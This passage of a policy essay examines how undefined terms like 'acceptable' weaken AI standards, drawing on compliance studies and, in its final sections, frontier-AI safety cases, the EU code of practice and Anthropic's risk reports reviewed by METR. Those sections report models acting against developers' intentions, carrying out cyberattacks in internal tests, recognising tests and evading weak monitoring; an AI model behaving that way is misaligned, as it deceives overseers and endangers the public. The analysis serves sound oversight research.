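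The process improved the software considerably. The first version, a reconstruction of the original, chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time. Technical tests then showed a problem that was not visible from accuracy alone: the model's average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it assigned all four emotions equal probability. The team also found that it could not test for fairness because it had no information about the age, sex or race of the people in its training images. The team added these labels and more images, and built a larger model.

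The new version reached 68.19% accuracy, above the required minimum of 60%. Accuracy differed by up to 7.85 percentage points between racial groups, which the team considered acceptable. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 or over. The team could not find more training images of this group, and accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, also below the minimum, but the team expected it could prevent blurring in use. The team concluded that the system met the requirements for reliability and fairness.

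Each of these decisions is defensible for an art installation, and Autischer and colleagues state that the age gap would need fixing before certification for other uses. But the same software would have failed under either a minimum of 70% or a rule that every age group must reach 60%. The certificate depended on limits and exceptions that another team could have set differently.

One case cannot show how companies will behave. These researchers had no product to sell and published their weak results, while a company with a launch date might be less candid. The study supports using self-assessment to find faults, because the questions led the team to run tests it had not run before, but it gives less reason to trust a self-assessment's final verdict.

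### The case for leaving the decision to providers

Some arguments for standards like these have already been made for medical devices. No single error limit would suit hiring tools, melanoma software and exam marking alike. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work" across so many uses.

The provider also knows its system better than a standards committee does. Elm's survey of recruiters, for example, is relevant evidence that no committee would have had.

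Who has the right to decide is also unclear. If a committee of unelected technical experts wrote 5% into a standard, it would be making social policy in a document most citizens will never see.

But a standard can attach different requirements to different situations, as the draft on logging does. CEN tells the provider to choose a level of traceability "appropriate to its intended purpose", but the draft also has a table of questions about each hazardous situation. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm. A table for accuracy could require a lower error rate for decisions that a person can't appeal against.

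Providers' knowledge is a reason to let them propose limits, but they have the same conflict of interest as device manufacturers. A hiring tool's provider is paid by employers, who save time when the tool rejects more people.

A company has even less legitimate authority than a committee to decide how much interference with other people's rights is acceptable. If engineers on a committee should not decide this because nobody elected them, it is odd to leave it to engineers at Elm. This is a reason to give the decision to a legislature, a regulator or a court.

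### Four proposed repairs

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding sector standards to the general ones. The general standards would define shared terms and principles, while each sector standard, such as one for hiring or medical imaging, would identify the likely problems and the right tests. The Commission's request already allows this and asks for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. By contrast, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of general standards, with sector rules only when strictly necessary.

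A hiring standard could require both Damson and Elm to report wrongful rejections, separately for women and men, using the same definition. That alone would remove much of their freedom to pick flattering metrics. The standard might still set no limit on these errors, because hiring software companies would have the strongest reasons to join the committee and they, too, could settle on vague wording. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that making standards more specific will answer the value questions, but medical device committees have set limits for particular products. The bigger obstacle may be a shortage of experts, since JTC 21 has had trouble finding enough for its general standards.

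Tamponi and colleagues also want the European standards organisations to run a shared repository of tests, benchmarks and practical experience. Providers could suggest new methods without waiting years for a revision of the standards. The repository would serve as a public reference for the "state of the art", and a regulator could ask a provider why it had ignored a well-known test. The researchers warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months and that a similar OECD catalogue is out of date, so someone would have to pay for continuous maintenance. Without firm guidance on which test suits which use, providers could also choose the easiest one.

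A third proposal is for providers to publish more of their decisions. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in a 2024 article cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, call for "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use could make informed value judgements. The Act already requires providers to state accuracy levels in their instructions to customers, but providers can keep the reasoning behind a limit in technical files that only authorities see.

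Providers could publish their limits with little effort, and no committee would have to agree on a number. If Damson published its 5% limit, an authority could ask Elm why it needed 15%. But disclosure works best when the reader has an interest in the right outcome, and an employer comparing the two tools might well prefer Elm's because it leaves fewer candidates to interview. Trade unions, equality bodies and journalists would have to use the figures on the applicants' behalf.

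Finally, the Commission could set limits itself through common specifications, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deals with common specifications in six other product laws, including those on machinery and batteries.

The Commission is accountable to the European Parliament and the member states, so it has a better claim than a standards committee or a company to decide how many qualified applicants a tool may reject. However, it would face heavy lobbying and would find it no easier than JTC 21 to get the missing technical knowledge. It could start by setting limits for only a few common uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, where many people face the same kind of decision and good tests exist or would be fairly easy to develop.

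## Evidence on undefined terms and box-ticking

A company that may decide for itself what "acceptable" means could show compliance by writing policies, producing documents or appointing officers, without changing what the rule was meant to change. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance. Researchers have looked for it in American workplaces, chemical plants and hiring software and have found plenty, but it is harder to show that vague wording caused it.

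### How an unclear duty turns into an office

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described the process in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). Her subject was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her research, the Act did not clearly define "discrimination", so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance. Her account, together with her later work, has four steps:

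1. The law imposes an unclear duty. An employer wants to look law-abiding without giving up control over whom it hires and promotes.
2. The employer creates something visible, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same structures to other employers as what the law requires. This also makes their own jobs more important.
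4. Once most large employers have these structures, courts and officials start to accept them as evidence of fair treatment.

By the fourth step, employers have helped to define the law that they are supposed to obey.

Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to model when they created equal opportunity offices and rules. Those more exposed to public scrutiny, such as government agencies, tended to create them sooner. This is good evidence for the second step, but she measured whether the structures existed, not whether discrimination fell. All 346 organisations were subject to the same Act, so she could not compare them with employers under a clearer one. She blamed the ambiguity of employment law, but also its focus on procedures instead of results and its weak enforcement.

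*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the fourth step using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had treated people fairly because such structures existed, without examining whether the structures worked.

Some of the structures do work, though. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for the results, through a committee or a dedicated post, led to the broadest increases. An equal opportunity office can therefore be useful in one company and merely symbolic in another, and an assessor can't tell the difference by checking only that the office exists.

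### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was close to a pure test of open wording with no outside check. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's US trade association launched the programme, which had six codes with over 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

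The codes told companies what to do but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could arguably satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data from a federal register of toxic emissions on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

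Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Once it started, members improved no faster than non-members, and most estimates suggest they improved more slowly. In one comparison, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by about 2 points among members.

The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members' slower progress relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant. Their models explained little of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start. Emissions across the industry also fell by nearly half over the period.

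Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. The first found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The second found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. If both are right, the same open-ended codes made plants safer but failed to reduce pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion is obvious and expensive for the company, while slightly higher emissions are neither. British mine owners and New Zealand builders differed in much the same way.

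By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that more successful programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have a clear and impartial way to evaluate compliance, often through third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. King does not list precise wording, but it is hard to evaluate compliance clearly if nobody knows what counts as complying.

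### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, leaves about as much open to companies as Responsible Care did. It requires an organisation to have an environmental policy, set its own targets and commit to continual improvement, but it sets no limits on emissions. The main difference is that a company seeking a certificate has to pass an audit by an outside certifier.

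In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's history of emissions and violations, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek a certificate. They called the standard's sword "weak" because its monitoring and sanctions were limited. Responsible Care had hardly any monitoring or sanctions at that time.

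Outside audits may well have made the difference, since neither text told companies how much to reduce, but the two programmes also covered different industries and years. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association, whereas companies sought ISO 14001 certificates individually, often because customers wanted them. Statistical corrections for which companies choose to join are also never fully reliable.

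Aravind and Christmann (2011) argued that some firms get certified for legitimacy and then implement the standard poorly. They found that the quality of implementation affected a facility's environmental performance, so outsiders may not be able to judge how well a facility performs from its certificate alone.

This result and Potoski and Prakash's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because certified plants can do better on average even if many of them change nothing. Suppose that, of 100 certified plants of equal size, 60 implement the standard properly and cut emissions by 10%, while the other 40 only keep the paperwork in order and cut nothing. The average cut would be 6%. If uncertified plants cut their emissions by 2%, certification would appear to work, even though 40 of the certified plants made no cuts.

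Boiral (2007) found this sort of gap in case studies of nine certified organisations, where what managers said about ISO 14001 often differed from what people did. Nine cases cannot show how common the problem is. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) gives a better idea of its causes. It found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and the sanctions they expected. Because firms certified to the same standard work from the same text, loose wording can at most explain why they had a choice, not why some took the standard more seriously than others.

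### New York's hiring-algorithm law

The closest test involving AI comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants that they use one of these tools.

The audit has to report impact ratios by sex and ethnicity. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US officials have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

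The required measurement is fairly exact, but it is less clear who has to make it. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's definition of that phrase, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

An employer that scores applicants with software needs an audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight and interviews and experience 30% each. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 33%, interviews 34% and experience 33%. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so hardly anyone except the employer can check whether a tool meets the term's definition. An employer that wants to avoid the law can adjust the weights slightly or just describe its process differently.

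For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, some may have sent notices by email, and some had probably decided that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit was required because employers largely decide whether the law covers them. Reid Skibell, a New York lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it.

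The study was limited because it took place within five months of the law taking effect and sampled mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates. But a longer search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that the earlier study examined, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer with a bad result could reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than a fine of up to $1,500 a day, which comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

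An audit can also follow the rules and still mislead. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also selects four of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women is 46 out of 140, or 33%, and the ratio is 0.66. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way.

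For tools that score applicants, the prescribed metric is the share of each group with a score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between the two shares is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. The metric is precise, but it misses this disparity because the employer's cutoff is far above the median.

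Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools were misrouted. The agency had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32.

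Unclear rules could have produced some of that disagreement. But the comptroller blamed the agency's methods, since its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the recommendations.

The city may soon provide a better test of what went wrong. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned the law firm's clients in November that the agency had more money and staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If the agency investigates more employers under the same definition and hundreds of audits appear, weak enforcement was the main obstacle. The definition was the main obstacle if most employers instead reply that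 their tools are out of scope and the agency cannot prove otherwise.

### Exact limits that did not help

Exact limits did not prevent widespread box-ticking in the Indian state of Gujarat, which suggests that loose wording is not its main cause. The state required many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions against numerical limits, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of exhaust gas. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

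*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

The researchers and the state regulator changed auditors' incentives at about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, mostly at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly in the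 reformed one, so the result cannot be explained by the selection of more honest auditors.

The limits stayed the same throughout, so wording cannot explain the improvement. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

In a second experiment by Duflo and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of plants about twice as often as usual, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. The researchers estimated that the chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The valuable discretion in this case belonged to the inspector, not the company.

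European car makers also met an exact limit without achieving its purpose. From 2014, new diesel car models could emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in a laboratory test with a fixed sequence of speeds. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide contained software that could recognise a test and reduce emissions during it.

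EU law was less precise about emissions on the road. It required cars to comply "in normal use", but let makers turn down the emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. Several makers used this exception to weaken the controls in cool weather, which in much of Europe means most of the year. In 2020 the Court of Justice limited the exception to preventing sudden and immediate damage. Because the cars met the precise requirements and failed the loosely worded ones, they are a poor example of precision failing.

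In 2017 the EU added an on-road test using portable equipment, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams. Diesel cars approved under the new test have emitted far less on the road. Better wording probably explains some of the drop, but the test also followed a scandal that cost Volkswagen tens of billions of euros and made regulators more suspicious.

A precise limit can make behaviour worse, because companies can plan to stay just within it. Under one test in the old US accounting rules, a company had to show a lease as a debt if the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The international rules instead used the phrase "the major part" of the asset's life. A company that wanted to keep a machine with a ten-year life off its books could stay under the US limit by signing a lease for seven years and five months.

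Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) gave experienced preparers of company accounts a lease to classify under either a more or a less precise standard. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company's finances look better. This is a rare study that changes the wording and keeps the rest of the case the same. But the decisions were hypothetical, and auditors, regulators and shareholders may later question an accountant's judgement. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool under the AI Act can expect less such scrutiny.

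### Wording, payment or the chance of a check

Put side by side, the cases differ in more than their wording.

| Case | Did the text set a level to reach? | Who checked? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No | The company | Members cut emissions no faster than others |
| ISO 14001 in the US | No | A certifier paid by the company | Certified plants cut emissions more |
| New York hiring law | No, only a metric | An auditor paid by the employer, and a city agency that relied on complaints | Few audits appeared |
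| Gujarat, usual system | Yes | An auditor chosen and paid by the plant | Most violations went unreported |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Yes, the same one | An auditor assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | Honest reports and less pollution |
| EU diesel cars before 2017 | Yes, in the laboratory | A test service paid by the maker | Cars passed the test and exceeded the limit on the road |

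The two Gujarat rows are the only pair in which the checking changes while the text stays the same, and the difference between them is large. No pair changes the text while keeping the checking the same, so none of the studies of pollution or hiring isolates the effect of wording. The best-supported conclusion is therefore about auditors' incentives. The evidence on how often to check is mixed, since customers' monitoring seemed to matter in China but doubling inspections in Gujarat achieved little.

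This doesn't mean wording is unimportant. A company that ignores a requirement faces an expected penalty of roughly

c × h × b × F

where c is the chance that somebody checks, h is the chance that the checker reports honestly, b is the chance that the wording lets the checker prove a breach, and F is the penalty. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the others almost irrelevant.

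Suppose compliance costs a company €50,000, the penalty is €1 million and the chance of a check is 50%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Honest checker (h = 0.9) | Compliant checker (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise text (b = 0.9) | €405,000 | €45,000 |
| Undefined term (b = 0.05) | €22,500 | €2,500 |

Complying is the cheaper option for companies only when the text is precise and the checker is honest. If a regulator makes the wording precise but lets companies choose obliging auditors, it will get false reports of compliance, as Gujarat did when plants chose their own auditors. If the auditors are honest but the standard leaves "acceptable" undefined, the regulator will get accurate reports that the company has a policy on what is acceptable.

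The formula leaves out reputation, conscience and pressure from customers, which may explain why certified US plants did better than it would predict. It also depends on the precise text measuring the right thing, and the median scores in New York and the laboratory test for diesel cars show how easily a precise text can measure the wrong thing.

By this reasoning, precise AI standards would have the most effect where an independent body checks the system and the least where providers certify themselves. Notified bodies fall in between, because manufacturers choose and pay them, as the breast implant maker PIP did.

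A regulator could test the effect of wording directly by recruiting 200 providers of hiring tools and randomly giving half of them a clause requiring "appropriate accuracy" and the other half a clause that names the error rates to measure and sets a maximum for each. The same assessors would examine both groups for the same fee, and a separate team would measure how many qualified applicants each tool rejected. If the two groups rejected similar numbers, critics of vague standards would need another explanation for box-ticking. A large difference would give standards committees the first good estimate of how many more qualified applicants are rejected when a term is left undefined.

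## Undefined terms in safety claims about frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, increasingly publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. No harmonised standard covers these models yet, so the companies rely on their own safety policies and a voluntary EU code of practice. Under both, the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, as providers do under the draft standards for high-risk systems.

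### A safety case with an open claim

Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. It consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an argument for the claim, and evidence supporting the argument. Suppose a developer called Fir wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, an ability criminals could misuse. A very short safety case might look like this.

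| Part | Fir's text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk that the model helps criminals break into computers is acceptable. |
| Argument | The risk is acceptable if the safeguards block at least 99% of harmful requests. |
| Evidence | In a test with 10,000 harmful requests, the safeguards blocked 9,940. |

The evidence is good. The model answered 0.6% of the requests, with a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points, so Fir has met its limit comfortably. An outside reviewer could repeat the test, get the same result and find no mistake in the document.

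But Fir chose the 99% threshold. If it had chosen 99.9%, the same test would have shown that the model was not ready. If criminals send the model two million harmful requests a year, it will answer 12,000 of them, and Fir has given no reason why 12,000 is acceptable. It also chose to count requests instead of criminals. Someone who sends 100 different requests, each with a 0.6% chance of success, has about a 45% chance of getting at least one answer.

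To support its claim, Fir would have to estimate how many of the 12,000 answers lead to break-ins that would not otherwise have happened, and then explain why the public should tolerate that many. Better tests would help only with the estimate.

Fir could avoid the problem by claiming only that "the safeguards block at least 99% of requests like those in our test." The evidence fully supports that claim, and readers can decide for themselves whether 99% is enough. The word "acceptable" makes the safety case sound as if Fir had settled that question too.

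### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it sets no numerical threshold for how safe the model has to be.

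The code of practice is supposed to supply the detail. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in 2024, and nearly a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part. The experts published three drafts, followed by the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

In this process, unlike JTC 21's, the experts controlled the text and national bodies did not vote, so a minority could not defeat a draft. But the code was voluntary and would achieve little if nobody signed it, which gave the largest developers a different kind of leverage. Campaigners complained that these companies also had privileged access to the drafters through separate meetings. Most leading Western developers eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused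 to sign.

Providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard is available. The European Commission has endorsed the code but notes that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". A signatory can therefore credibly cite the code when the AI Office asks how it complies, but it still bears the burden of proof.

Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines "appropriate" tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also allow a safety margin, and may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

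Requiring measurable tiers is better than leaving "acceptable" undefined. Fir could not define its top tier as "seriously dangerous". It would have to state in advance which further capability would concern it, with a definition such as "completes half of the tasks in this set of simulated break-ins". But Fir picks the tasks and the percentage, and another signatory could set the same tier at 10%. Fir can also revise its framework when a model gets close to a tier, as long as it records what it changed and why.

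The AI Office could object that Fir's tiers are not "appropriate". It has been able to act on such an objection since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. But it still has no published number to compare with Fir's 50%.

A harmonised standard might provide a common definition, but none seems close. According to the Commission, the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. A future standard for general-purpose models could make matters worse if it copied the rule that each company defines its own tiers, because the presumption of conformity would then cover those tiers.

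### What changed between the drafts

The clearest loosening between the drafts was in which risks a company must assess. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the first four were compulsory, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code kept the same four.

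The legal argument for dropping discrimination is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too. The counter-argument is that one frontier model may power the hiring tools of thousands of employers and spread the same bias to all of them. The change shortened the list of risks but left the method for judging them as it had been since the first draft, with the company writing its own framework.

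The final code still lists automated AI research among the capabilities that a company should consider when it looks for sources of systemic risk. A company can therefore treat very fast AI-driven research as a contributor to loss of control, but doesn't have to define a tier for it.

The final wording on publication is also loose. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, but they must publish summaries only if doing so is "necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that would rather not publish can argue that publication isn't necessary.

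In general, the drafters used open wording so that the commitments could keep up with a fast-changing technology. They also invoked the precautionary principle in the code for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and asked companies to consider where research is heading. Open wording is sensible here because a rule that covered only measured harms would miss those that nobody can measure yet.

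### What "low" risk meant at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing something close to safety cases in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe, and rates it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with the rating but disputed part of the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

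METR has reached the same kind of verdict several times since. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

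The undefined term "very low" made little difference in that case, because the survey would have been just as small if Anthropic had claimed a risk below 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a harder case. It divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) into eight claims, several with subclaims. This makes it much easier to see where a critic disagrees, but many of the claims depend on words of degree. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

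Readers can put very different numbers on those words. One reader might take them to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 75% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25%. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which leaves a risk of 5%. The second figure is 20 times the first, and both readers could describe their result as low.

Anthropic had also raised its overall rating for this kind of risk since February, from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to security incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The public could see from the new rating that the risk had gone up, but not by how much, because neither rating had a number attached.

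METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report came nowhere near confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

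Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They had seen only the company's internal report, so it was easier for them to criticise its evidence than to provide their own.

Both organisations called the risk "low", but they disagreed about why, and a reader who saw only that word would miss the disagreement. The risk may stay low when the next model arrives if safeguards are keeping it low, but it could rise with every release if it is low because the models are not capable enough. Anthropic could have exposed the difference by stating a limit on capability, such as "our models cannot yet complete these ten steps of a sabotage attempt unnoticed". Both organisations could then have checked the same fact, and everyone would have known which result would mean the reassurance no longer held.

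More precise wording would have solved only part of the problem. The reviewers doubted whether Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk, and that doubt would apply equally to a numerical claim.

### When has AI sped up research enough?

Anthropic's safety policy has a much more definite threshold for another risk, that AI could speed up AI research so much that models become dangerous faster than researchers can make them safe. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold from the August report as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". It applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or expects it.

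In August, Anthropic said that it had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company told investors, in its stock market listing paperwork, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

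People can disagree about whether a doubling has happened, even though a doubling is a number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

METR's two findings leave out details needed to tell whether that amounts to a doubling due to AI. Suppose the models used to gain 10 points a year on some ability scale and now gain 20, and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI would then have raised the pace from 10 to 18, just short of a doubling. But AI may already have been helping in the earlier period. If the pace without any AI help was 8 points a year, the increase is 12, and 80% of it brings the pace to 17.6, more than twice 8. Two careful analysts could therefore reach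 opposite conclusions from the same graph, much as Anthropic and METR leaned different ways about the July models.

People could also disagree about what had to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before its announcement, Anthropic published a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

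The word "expected" probably helped, because measuring a change in the pace of research takes months, and a company that waited to observe a doubling would find out after it had happened. Anthropic says it did not base its decision on what it had observed from current models, so a threshold that counted only observed speed-up might not have been triggered in November. The drawback is that the company makes the forecast, so it has some control over when it crosses the threshold. The announcement came five days after METR published its findings and during preparations for the listing, but the dates alone don't establish whether either affected the decision.

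The larger obstacle for outsiders was secrecy. METR had unusually good access, including about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The paper also notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even if the threshold had been perfectly precise, readers would still have had to take METR's word for the result.

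### Publishing limits before the tests

Developers say it is too early for fixed limits, and METR's assessment partly supports them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. If people with that much access cannot agree on how fast research is going, a regulator would struggle to write a limit that lasts five years. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its own report that a model may recognise tests of dangerous behaviour more often than researchers believe.

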